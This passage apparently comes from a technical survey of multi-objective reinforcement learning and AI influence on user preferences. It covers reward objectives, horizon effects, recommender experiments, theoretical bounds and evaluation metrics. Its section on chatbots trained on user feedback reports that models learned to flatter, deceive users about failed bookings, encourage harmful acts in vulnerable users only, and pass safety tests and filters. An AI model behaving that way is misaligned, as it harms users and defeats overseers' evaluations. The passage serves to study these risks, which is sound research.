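| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keeping her as she was, or changing her to meet her first goals | Locks in Bob's beliefs and makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the agent | Changes that serve those preferences | Also makes Derek a poet, and gives up on improving her preferences beyond their natural course |
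| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no change to how her preferences develop | None | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Changes that pay off at once | Produces clickbait and plans poorly |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Changes that serve that version's goals | Needs a moral choice, and can still lead away from the chosen version |
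| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Changes that every version finds at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

With some simplifications, these objectives resemble ones already in use. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, because users click according to their tastes at that moment. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to final reward, because people score a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Long training against a fixed reward model is closer to initial reward.

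ParetoUD is the most cautious attempt to allow helpful influence. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires every reachable version of the person to rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other passing policy Pareto-dominates. The comparison is across versions of the person, rather than across preference dimensions as on an ordinary Pareto front. In Bob's case, natural Bob objects to any influence, so only inaction passes.

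Even this rule can permit questionable influence. Charlie would like to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and scores his day at −1. An AI can make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, so that he drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers this to inaction, and ParetoUD selects it. But anxious Charlie scores his day at −5, so if the two versions' scores are comparable at all, the AI has made his days worse.

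### Why shorter horizons help only partly

It takes three steps for influencing Bob to become worthwhile, so an obvious remedy is to make the system plan only one or two steps ahead. A shorter horizon rules out slow forms of influence and leaves less time for faster ones to make up for the reward they lose at first. Carroll and colleagues prove a converse for deterministic problems in which the person can change only once. If her long-run average score after the change exceeds the best average available without it, real-time reward favours influence once the horizon is long enough.

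But a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does. Clickbait scores well at first, then leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later scores. A system that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for that drop and chooses clickbait. Looking further ahead gives it an incentive to avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a system discover how to make people addicted, which takes several steps to learn.

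A constructed example from Carroll and colleagues shows several effects of the horizon. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative. The person's reward function doesn't change until after the first step.

| Horizon | Total from influence | Total from doing nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
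| 1 | −10 | 1 | The agent cannot yet change her judgement |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Influence is possible but does not pay |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence pays |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence still pays |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Influence no longer pays |

An engineer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create the incentive she meant to prevent. A horizon of five steps or fewer would avoid it, but she would need to know the payoffs to know that. A real system can also influence people in many ways at once, each with its own range of dangerous horizons.

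### Why modelling the person's state is not enough

Another idea is to include the person's cognitive state in the ordinary state, so that a single reward function can depend on it. Someone still has to choose the reward for showing conspiracy theories to influenced Bob, and adding his cognitive state gives no reason to prefer one value over another. Using influenced Bob's own score of 100 gives real-time reward, with the incentive already described, while using natural Bob's score of −100 gives a different objective.

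Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary decision process can represent any of these choices. The process stores the whole history in its state and gives one reward at the end, equal to the total the chosen objective assigns to that history. This construction works whether or not the objective leads the agent to manipulate people.

A good model of how people change is still useful. Without one, an agent cannot predict that its recommendations will make someone a conspiracy theorist, so nobody can penalise the change before it happens.

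### Recommenders that shifted simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* tests such a penalty on simulated users. Their preferences are points on a circle, and most start near 130 degrees. Users choose more predictably in two other regions, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their preferences there. Users' preferences also shift towards what they expect to see.

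The experiment compared a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement. It then retrained both on the equally weighted sum of three scores: engagement, the chosen items' value under users' initial preferences, and their value under the "natural" preferences users would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
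|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.7 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.3 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.9 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.1 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by driving users into one region, where they enjoyed items they would earlier have valued at about zero. The penalty cut its engagement by 30%, to slightly below that of the ordinary myopic recommender. The separate columns are better evidence that the penalty changed what users saw than the high sum in the last row, because the recommender in that row was trained to maximise exactly this sum.

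These scores depend on knowing users' true preferences, which a real company cannot observe. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* therefore also trains a neural network to infer preferences, and how they change, from records of what users saw and chose. A penalised long-term recommender trained only on this learned model reached a true sum of 15.5, against 3.4 for an unpenalised one. This is encouraging because the method does not require observing preferences directly or testing a harmful recommender on users.

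The learned model was less reliable as a warning system. For the unpenalised long-term recommender in the table, it estimated a value of 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by natural ones, but the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. Although it still ranked the recommenders correctly, a company that only checked whether the values were positive would have approved the harmful one.

The setup guaranteed that shifting users' preferences would increase the agent's reward. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can find such an opportunity, but not how often real platforms contain one. Random recommendations are also a doubtful substitute for having no recommender, since they influence people too.

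### Language models trained on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots instead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models. They then trained it to make replies that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely. The simulations used about 128,000 different opening prompts in four settings.

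| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking | Hearing no mention of a failed booking, which they could not see | To claim success or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice | A conversation after a harmful act that they turned out to enjoy | To play down the risks and nudge them towards the act |
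| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Only the advice setting is close to preference influence in the strict sense. The user starts out undecided, the model affects what he does, and his experience then changes how he rates the rest of the conversation. In the therapy and politics settings, users already hold the view that the model flatters, and in the booking setting, the model deceives them about a fact. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic because its simulated users have a good experience whenever they choose the harmful act.

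In the most worrying result, only 2% of users in a version of the therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Even a test with the right kinds of conversation could miss the problem if it reported only an average, because a model that harms every vulnerable user and nobody else has an overall harm rate of just 2%.

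Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- *Mixing in safety data.* This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
- *Filtering the conversations.* A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations that it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped. In the booking setting it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy and politics settings, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter.

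These results are much stronger evidence about training incentives than about people. In most settings the chatbot and the simulated users started as copies of the same model, so the chatbot may have learned to exploit weaknesses that real users don't share. The conversations also lasted only one or two turns. Training over up to ten turns was unstable and did not clearly increase harmful behaviour, so the study provides little evidence about the slow influence that long horizons might encourage.

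More recent evidence involves real people but covers only part of the problem. In 2026 experiments by Shi and colleagues, talking to a chatbot made people more willing to choose one again, though nobody had trained the chatbot to produce that change. In 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on real users' ratings and the model became sycophantic, but OpenAI did not report measuring whether users' preferences changed. A direct test would train an agent on real people's approval and compare their later preferences with those of a control group. Williams and colleagues note that repeatedly deploying and retraining a model on real users would be very costly.

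### When influence is legitimate

Preventing all influence would also prevent some influence that people want. In the exercise example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she is exercising, she scores a nudge at 100 and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired.

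Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so any objective that depends only on the payoffs and on how actions change the person must treat the two cases alike. Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone has to appeal to something else, such as the kind of change or how it came about.

The simplest standard is to follow the person's initial wishes. This protects Bob, but it also leaves Diana on the couch if her initial wishes are the ones she has when she is tired. The standard supports the nudge if it instead uses her wishes from that morning, when she was energetic and asked for reminders. An agent that follows initial wishes therefore needs a reason for choosing one starting point over another, and the most recent wishes may only reflect how tired the person is.

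Judging influence by whether the person later endorses it gives the intuitive answer for Diana, who is glad of the nudge afterwards. But it also permits the influence on Bob and on Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about unhealthy food, because both are glad afterwards too. A stricter version asks what the person would endorse if she were calm, impartial and fully informed. Bob would probably object and Diana might well agree. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a real person can be put in that state, so the agent would have to guess her answer, and a wrong guess could justify almost anything. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, language models also produced written reasoning that justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being.

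On a view that puts autonomy first, Diana's consent to the influence matters more than her mood afterwards. A trainer that she chose, that nudges her openly and that she can switch off respects her autonomy far better than one that secretly makes her feel guilty. The view also objects to the influence on Bob, because he never agreed to become a conspiracy theorist. This seems to draw the line in the right place, but the decision process above can't express it directly, because its reward functions score the agent's actions, not changes from one reward function to another. Earlier consent can also conflict with later consent. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food, so when she makes one, the assistant has to override one of her two instructions.

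Requiring every version of the person to approve is the strictest standard, and it forbids the nudge under the payoffs above. It becomes more reasonable if tired Diana also cares about her fitness. Suppose she dislikes the nudge by 5 but values the workout that follows at 20. She then scores nudging at 15 and the couch at 10, so both versions of her prefer the nudge. This standard therefore lets an agent help people act on preferences they already wish they had, but not introduce them to something they would at first reject.

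Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition of optimal behaviour will resolve all such cases, and suggest aiming for acceptable behaviour instead. People help friends whose preferences are changing, even though they have no theory of whose judgement counts. A decent human trainer might remind Diana once, give an honest reason and accept a refusal. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a change budget with a similar aim. It would let her come to like exercise gradually, but limit how far and how fast the trainer could push her.

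Acceptable behaviour is harder to train for than a high score, because someone has to judge what is acceptable. If Diana is the judge, the trainer has an incentive to influence her standards as well. An outside judge avoids that problem but may miss subtle influence. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the language model that filtered conversations was good at recognising open encouragement of harm in the therapy and politics settings, but much worse at recognising subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

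## What can be proved, and under which assumptions

Theorems about these agents assume it is settled whose judgement counts. Even then, a full guarantee for the walking robot would have to show three things: that the learned rewards match what people think of each dimension, that the policy is close to the best one for the weights the owner gives, and that it stays close to the best when she changes them. Most theorems establish one of these and assume the others. For example, Drago and colleagues bound the error in rewards learned from comparisons, but their results about Pareto-optimal policies assume that training finds the best policy for those rewards. Most results about the second and third requirements assume that the agent knows the rewards exactly.

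### Adding up the errors

A short calculation shows how errors at each stage combine. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and each learned reward is within *e* of the true one at every step. The weights sum to one, so the weighted reward is also within *e*, however many dimensions there are. Over a whole walk, the error in a policy's value is at most

$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \cdots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

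With *e* = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, this is 2, and the highest possible return is 100.

The agent can lose twice as much, because it may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one. If training also stops ε short of the best policy for the learned rewards, the total loss is at most

$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon .$$

*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) uses the same argument to let an agent plan for a rounded version of the reward someone requests.

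The loss can easily come close to the bound. Suppose the agent estimates that one gait is worth 0.52 per step and another 0.51, when their true values are 0.50 and 0.53. It picks the first and loses 0.03 per step, or 3 in total, while the bound allows a loss of 4.

Errors in the weights add to the same bound. If the owner's true speed weight is 0.65 and the robot uses 0.70, this error changes the weighted reward by at most 0.05 per step. With *e* = 0.02 and ε = 3, the robot can then lose up to 2 × (0.02 + 0.05) × 100 + 3 = 17. The error in the weights accounts for 10 of that, more than the other two errors together.

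Accuracy on a set of clips can't establish *e*, because *e* is the largest error anywhere. A human-likeness score might be within 0.02 of the true value on every clip people compared, yet be 1 instead of 0 for a twitching pose nobody saw. If the robot can hold that pose, it can collect a learned return of 100 and a true return of 0. With *e* = 1, the bound is 200, more than any policy could lose.

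### Why a few policies can serve every weight vector

A convex coverage set is a set of policies that includes a best policy for every linear weighting of the objectives. Any problem with finitely many states and actions has a finite convex coverage set, because fixing the weights gives an ordinary problem with one reward, and such a problem always has a best policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies of this kind, so a coverage set never needs more than 59,049 policies.

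Usually far fewer are enough. Take policies A and C from earlier, with returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) for speed and human likeness, and add a brisk, fairly natural walk D with returns of (7, 6). At a speed weight of *w*, their weighted returns are

$$A: 10w, \qquad D: 6+w, \qquad C: 10-10w .$$

C is best when *w* is below 4/11 (about 0.36), D is best between 4/11 and 2/3, and A is best above 2/3. Three policies are therefore enough for infinitely many weight vectors. Without D, the robot would lose at most 1.5. This largest loss occurs at equal weights, where D scores 6.5 and A and C each score 5. A and C alone are therefore an approximate coverage set with an error of 1.5.

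A robot with continuous joint angles may have a smoothly curved front. No finite set of policies is then exact, but the error budget still gives an approximate set. With γ = 0.99 and two dimensions, an engineer could train the best policy at speed weights of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Every requested speed weight is within 0.05 of one of these ten, so the nearest policy loses at most 10 out of 100. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 by the same argument takes 100 policies.

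### Training at the corner weights

An engineer can find the switching points without a grid. The GPI-LS algorithm trains only at *corner weights*, which are the weights where policies found so far tie for best and the extremes where one dimension has all the weight. Alegre and colleagues introduced GPI-LS and GPI-PD in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023).

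In the example, training at the two extreme weights finds A and C, which tie at *w* = 0.5. Training at that weight finds D, which creates new corners at *w* = 4/11 and *w* = 2/3. Training at those two weights finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops.

Checking only the corner weights is enough. The best achievable score is a convex function of the weights because it is the maximum of straight lines. Between two neighbouring corners, the score of the current set is a single straight line. If the best achievable score meets that line at both corners, it cannot rise above the line between them, because it is convex.

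When there are several corners, GPI-LS uses generalised policy improvement to decide where to train next. Combining the stored policies, as described earlier, already guarantees some improvement at each corner, and the algorithm picks the corner with the largest guaranteed improvement. If every training run returns an optimal policy for its weights, GPI-LS finds a convex coverage set in a finite number of rounds.

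Deep reinforcement learning rarely meets that condition. If the run at equal weights got stuck on a gait with returns of (5, 5), it would appear to offer no improvement over A and C, and the algorithm would stop without finding D.

### Guarantees for dents in the front

Corner weights can't lead to a policy that no linear weights select, such as policy B in the original example. This matters when the robot has to act deterministically. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) handles such cases with IPRO, an algorithm that breaks the search for the Pareto front into a sequence of constrained single-objective problems. Constraints can select policies in a dent in the front, just as a minimum speed of 4 selected B.

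IPRO is guaranteed to converge, and at every step it gives an upper bound on the distance to any Pareto-optimal outcome it has not yet found. An engineer can therefore stop once this bound is too small to matter, which she could not judge from a plot of the policies found so far.

### When small changes in the weights have small effects

An agent that is near-best for every weight vector can still be hard to steer. In the example with A, C and D, moving the speed weight from 0.66 to 0.67 changes the best returns from (7, 6) to (10, 0). The owner would certainly notice this change, even though the weighted return stays almost the same.

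*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) proves that the smooth Chebyshev rule avoids such jumps in finite problems where the policy may randomise. For any set of positive weights, exactly one vector of average returns is best, and it is on the Pareto front. Every point on the front is best for some set of positive weights. If every weight stays above a fixed minimum, the best returns change by at most a constant times the change in the weights.

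The effect is easy to calculate if the robot has only A and C and chooses between them at random. With an ideal point of (10, 10) and a smoothing parameter μ, setting the derivative of the smooth Chebyshev formula to zero gives the best probability of choosing A:

$$p = w + \frac{\mu}{10}\ln\frac{w}{1-w},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. With μ = 1, moving *w* from 0.50 to 0.51 raises *p* from 0.50 to 0.514, and the average returns move from (5, 5) to (5.14, 4.86). Linear weights would select A outright at 0.51 and C outright at 0.49.

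The weights must be positive because, as before, a dimension with no weight cannot break ties.

The continuity also applies only to average returns. Each walk is still either A or C, so someone watching one walk at a time would not experience the control as smooth.

Kubo and colleagues also derive an algorithm for which ten times as many iterations cut the bound on the remaining error to a tenth. The bound applies to exact calculations in finite problems, and they offer no theory for neural networks. A neural-network version had the best average hypervolume rank on eight tasks with discrete actions, but its lead in average utility was within the margin of error. For simulated robots with continuous actions, the kind most of this research uses, they found the full update hard to implement stably and tested a simpler variant instead.

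### Weights chosen by an adversary

The results so far do not say how much experience an agent needs. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, answer this for an agent that knows the reward vector but not the physics. Before each episode, an adversary picks a weight vector and announces it. The agent's regret after *K* episodes is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^*(\mathbf{w}_k) - V^{\pi_k}(\mathbf{w}_k)\big],$$

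where *V*\*(**w**ₖ) is the best possible weighted return under that episode's weights and the second term is what the agent's policy πₖ earns on average. This is a demanding standard because the comparison policy changes with the weights. If the adversary alternates between caring only about speed and only about human likeness, a robot that always uses D loses 3 and 4 in turn, forever.

Wu and colleagues' algorithm keeps its regret within

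$$\tilde O\Big(\sqrt{\min\{d,S\}\,H^2 S A K}\Big)$$

with high probability, once *K* is large enough. Here *d* is the number of dimensions, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of steps in an episode. The Õ leaves out constants and logarithms.

With 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and 3 dimensions, the bound is about 693√*K*, so the bound on average regret per episode falls to 1, out of a possible 20, after about 480,000 episodes. Halving it takes four times as many episodes.

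The algorithm counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It then plans for the announced weights, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. What the robot learns about its physics while hurrying is still true when it strolls, so the adversary cannot make this knowledge useless by changing the weights. But the bound assumes that the adversary announces the weights and cannot change the rewards, so it does not cover unannounced drift. Son and colleagues' bound for drifting feedback covers some unannounced drift, but only for policies with a simple linear form.

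### Exploring before anyone states a preference

Wu and colleagues also consider an agent that must gather all its experience before it receives any weights. Their algorithm sets every reward to zero during this phase, so only the bonuses guide it and it seeks out whatever it has tried least. Afterwards it can plan for any weights with a loss of at most ε, if the number of episodes is about

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\min\{d,S\}\,H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

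With the same numbers and ε = 1, this is 9.6 million episodes. The full bound has a second term, *H*²*S*²*A*/ε, which is larger here, at 16 million. Ignoring logarithms, the second term is smaller than the first only when ε is less than 0.6, which is why the theorem applies only to small losses.

Wu and colleagues claimed nearly matching lower bounds, which would mean that no algorithm can avoid the factor min{*d*, *S*}. Wang points out a fault in the proof, which relies on actions that lead to *d* outcomes with almost equal probabilities. When the weights sum to one, any two of these actions differ in value by at most 2ε/*d*, but the proof assumes the agent needs an accuracy of ε/12. With 24 or more dimensions, every action is accurate enough, so the agent needs no data. The lower bound on regret builds on the same argument, but the upper bounds do not depend on it.

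Two newer results suggest that extra dimensions can require much less additional data. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, find a near-best policy for each of *M* known rewards. The number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of *M*, and their bound has no extra term that dominates at larger losses. Their algorithm computes an optimistic and a cautious estimate of what it can earn on each reward, then trains more on rewards where the two estimates are far apart. This addresses a problem MAESTRO had with language models, where a low score might already be the best achievable.

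A list does not include every mixture, though. A is best for speed alone and C for human likeness alone, but D is best at equal weights. An engineer could list a fine grid of weight vectors instead, but the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions *d*, so its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to *d* and most of the saving disappears.

Wang covers all mixtures at logarithmic cost, for an agent with a simulator that it can start in any state. The number of samples grows as

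$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\,1+\ln d\},$$

leaving out other logarithms, with *H* now standing for 1/(1 − γ). Going from three dimensions to six raises this by a third, whereas the bound of Wu and colleagues doubles. The saving comes from the way mixtures overlap. An agent can approximate any mixture by drawing rewards at random in proportion to their weights and taking a plain average. With 400 pairs of states and actions, 369 draws are enough to get within 0.1 everywhere, whether there are three dimensions or three thousand.

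| Result | Source of experience | What the agent must serve | Growth with more dimensions or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Whole episodes | Every weight vector | Proportional, up to the number of states |
| Chen and Zhang | Whole episodes | A finite list of rewards | Logarithmic |
| Wang | A simulator that can start anywhere | Every weight vector | Logarithmic, up to the number of states |

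These formulas describe how the number of samples needed grows, but they are no guide to how long to train. With its stated constants, Wang's theorem requires about 60 trillion samples of each action in each state for a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, 3 dimensions, γ = 0.99, a tolerated loss of 10 out of 100 and a 75% chance of success. An actual agent would presumably need far fewer.

### What finite tables leave out

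All three results are for tabular agents, which keep separate statistics for every state and action. Dividing 12 joint angles and speeds into ten levels each gives a trillion states, and the required experience grows at least in proportion to the number of states. A language model has a different state for every possible beginning of a reply. Practical agents rely on neural networks to generalise between states, which the proofs don't cover.

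*Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) studies exploration without a reward in linear Markov decision processes. Transition probabilities in these processes are linear in a set of features, so bounds can depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. An earlier bound that the paper cites grows with the cube of the number of features and the sixth power of the episode length, which is 64 million for episodes of 20 steps.

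Other rules for combining dimensions need their own proofs. Wu and colleagues' results extend to some nonlinear rules, but only those that apply to the rewards at each step. Chebyshev rules apply to average returns instead, and Qiu and colleagues give learning algorithms with guarantees for both the plain and smooth versions.

### One network for all the weights

In the tabular results, the agent can compute a separate policy for each request. De las Heras Molins and colleagues note that conditioning a single network on the preference weights does not guarantee that it selects the best policy for those weights.

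Lee and colleagues prove that if one conditioned model can come within ε of the best score at every weight vector, it is also within ε of the best possible worst case. The hard part is meeting that condition, which an engineer can partly test by training separate models at several weight vectors and measuring the largest gap between their scores and the conditioned model's. A large gap shows that the trained model falls short, but a small one doesn't rule out larger gaps at untested weights.

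They also show that training for the best average score can produce a model that performs badly on part of the weight range. Suppose one model scores 1 on 90% of weight vectors and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.8 on all of them. The first has the higher average, 0.9, but is useless to one owner in ten if owners' weights are spread evenly.

### Planners that learn from recordings

A guarantee for a diffusion planner has to account for two more sources of error, the sampler and the recordings. TORA's sampler, for example, only approximates the ideal probabilities of plans. If δ is the largest difference between the actual and ideal probability of any set of plans, and the returns of plans span a range of *R*, the expected return can differ from the ideal by at most δ*R*, but TORA's formula puts no limit on δ. In the earlier example, the robot passed the obstacle on the left in 16% of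 cases instead of 1%, so δ is 0.15 and the loss could be 15% of the range.

Missing recordings limit what any sampler can guarantee. Suppose every recording shows a walk worth 6 under the owner's new weights. Running would be worth 9 if the robot keeps its balance and 0 if it falls, and the recordings are the same in either case. A planner that runs with probability *p* loses 3(1 − *p*) relative to the best choice if the robot keeps its balance, and 6*p* if it falls. For any *p*, at least one of these losses is 2 or more.

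A guarantee based only on recordings therefore needs a condition on what they contain. A common condition is that the desired policy visits no combination of state and action more than *C* times as often as it appears in the recordings. An average error of *e* in the recordings then becomes an average error of at most *Ce* under that policy. If the robot runs in 1% of recorded steps but would run in half of its steps under the desired policy, *C* is at least 50. With *C* = 50, an average reward error of 0.002 in the recordings could become 0.1 per step under that policy, which adds up to a discounted total of 10 when γ = 0.99.

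For a steerable planner, this condition must hold for the best policy at every weight vector the owner might request. The Narrow versions of D4MORL contain no recordings from either end of the weight range. If the best behaviour at those ends appears nowhere else in the data, *C* is infinite there and the bound provides no guarantee.

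## Testing whether the agent follows the stated preference

The proofs cover small tabular problems or assume that training found the best policy, so an engineer has to test whether a neural network follows the preference weights it is given. Most researchers use measures from multi-objective optimisation, which score the set of outcomes an agent can produce, but a user also needs the agent to produce the outcome she asked for.

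Three invented agents illustrate the difference. Each pair of numbers gives an agent's returns for speed and human likeness, in that order. The first agent ignores the weights and always gets (7, 7). The second gets (8, 2) when speed has most of the weight, (5, 5) when the weights are equal, and (2, 8) when human likeness has most of the weight. The third gets the same outcomes in reverse, so someone who wants speed gets (2, 8). The table gives their results at speed weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

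| Measure | Ignores weights | Responds | Responds in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 49 | 37 | 37 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Expected utility, best available outcome | 7.00 | 6.44 | 6.44 |
| Expected utility, outcome produced | 7.00 | 6.44 | 3.56 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Rank correlation for speed | Undefined | 0.95 | −0.95 |

### Hypervolume and sparsity

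With two dimensions, hypervolume is the area that an agent's outcomes dominate, starting from a reference point **r** that is worse than all of them:

$$\mathrm{HV} = \mathrm{Vol}\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf v}\,[\mathbf r, \mathbf v]\Big).$$

Measured from (0, 0), the outcome (7, 7) has a hypervolume of 49, while the responsive agent's three overlapping rectangles cover a total area of 37. Yet a user with weights of (0.9, 0.1) gets 7.4 from the responsive agent and only 7 from the agent that reaches (7, 7). Hypervolume doesn't depend on which weights produced which outcome, so it also can't distinguish the second agent from the third.

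The ranking also depends on the reference point. Measured from (−10, −10), the areas are 289 for the agent that ignores weights and 297 for the responsive one, which reverses the ranking. De las Heras Molins and colleagues add that hypervolume favours outcomes in the middle of the range and requires a lot of computation when there are many dimensions.

The first agent is still the better choice for most people, because the responsive agent beats it only for speed weights above about 0.83 or below about 0.17. An agent can follow a user's stated preference perfectly and still give her poor results, so evaluations need to test both.

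Sparsity measures how large the gaps are between neighbouring outcomes. If the *N* outcomes on the front are sorted separately on each dimension *d*, it is

$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_d \sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\big(v_d^{(k)}-v_d^{(k+1)}\big)^2 .$$

A low value should mean that the user has finely spaced options, but an agent with only one behaviour has no gaps to measure. When a front contains only one point, the summary function in MO-Playground's *moplayground.utils.pareto* module duplicates it. The gap is then zero, so the least steerable agent possible gets a perfect score.

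### Two versions of expected utility

Expected utility is the average weighted return over many users' weights. Papers use the name for two different quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf w}\Big[\max_{\mathbf v}\, \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf w}\big[\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v_{\mathbf w}\big].$$

The first measure uses whichever of the agent's outcomes suits each user best. The second uses **v**_**w**, the outcome the agent actually produced when it received that user's weights. The two measures agree for the responsive agent. For the reversed agent, the first gives 6.44 and the second 3.56, because the agent produces the right outcomes but gives them to the wrong users.

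The first version suits a library of policies, from which someone can pick the best entry. It overstates the performance of a weight-conditioned policy, which has to find the right behaviour by itself. De las Heras Molins and colleagues define expected utility in the first way and criticise it on these grounds. MORL-Baselines, a widely used code library, also computes it over a front, according to its *Performance indicators* documentation. Bonin and colleagues use the outcome the agent produces. Anyone comparing published figures should check which version each paper used.

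Even the second version can't show whether an agent responds to its weights, since the agent that ignores them scores highest. To measure how much the weights contribute, testers can give an agent one user's weights, score the result by another user's, and see how much its average score changes. With the five test weights paired at random, the responsive agent's average falls from 6.44 to 5, the reversed agent's rises from 3.56 to 5, and the average for the agent that ignores its weights stays at 7.

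### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity measures whether an agent's returns have the same proportions as the weights:

$$\cos(\mathbf w,\mathbf v) = \frac{\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf v}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf v\rVert}.$$

The score ranks the three invented agents sensibly, but it doesn't measure how high the returns are, so (0.8, 0.2) scores the same as (8, 2). It also doesn't show the direction of an error. At equal weights, (8, 2) and (2, 8) both score 0.86, so a user can't tell from the score whether the agent is too fast or too slow.

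Cosine similarity between the returns and the weights can give the better policy a lower score. Policies A and B from earlier have returns of (10, 0) and (4, 4). At weights of (0.6, 0.4), A's weighted return is 6 and B's is 4, so an agent that maximises weighted return should choose A. But the cosine similarity is 0.83 for A and 0.98 for B. Relabelling with achieved trade-offs has the same problem, because the best returns for a given set of weights need not be in the same proportions as the weights.

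### Controllability by rank correlation

De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which changes in preference produce the desired changes in behaviour. They measure it one dimension at a time with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the weights with the order of the returns. If there are *n* pairs without ties and *d*ⱼ is the difference between the two ranks in pair *j*,

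$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Suppose speed weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give speed returns of 2, 5, 4, 8 and 9. The returns rank 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, so two ranks are off by one and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value of 1 means that the return always rises with its weight, 0 means that it has no overall tendency to rise or fall, and −1 means that it always falls as the weight rises.

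Rank correlation depends only on order, so returns of 2.00, 2.05, 2.04, 2.08 and 2.09 also give 0.9, although nobody would notice the difference between them. An evaluation that uses rank correlation should therefore also measure how much the returns differ.

A flat result can come from the task. If human likeness is already as high as it can go under every weight, or if the robot's actions can't affect it, even a perfect agent will show no change. If returns never vary, the correlation is undefined. Dimensions that support each other, such as arm swinging and efficiency in Janwani and colleagues' humanoid, can also leave little to trade off.

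If the weight on speed rises and the other weights shrink in proportion, a single agent that maximises its expected weighted return may keep the same speed or get faster, but it will never get slower. A slower policy could be best under the new weights only if it made up for the lost speed on the other dimensions. Those dimensions counted for more before the change, so that policy would already have been better than the old one. A clear fall in speed is therefore harder to attribute to the task, and suggests poor training or a score that differs from the reward used in training.

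This argument fails when other agents also respond to the weights. It also applies only to a sweep of one weight, because a test that varies all the weights at once can give a perfect agent a correlation below 1. The most direct check is to train a specialist on one dimension alone. If the specialist gets no more of that dimension than the steerable agent gets at a low weight, the task is probably the limit.

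### The three-game study of May 2026

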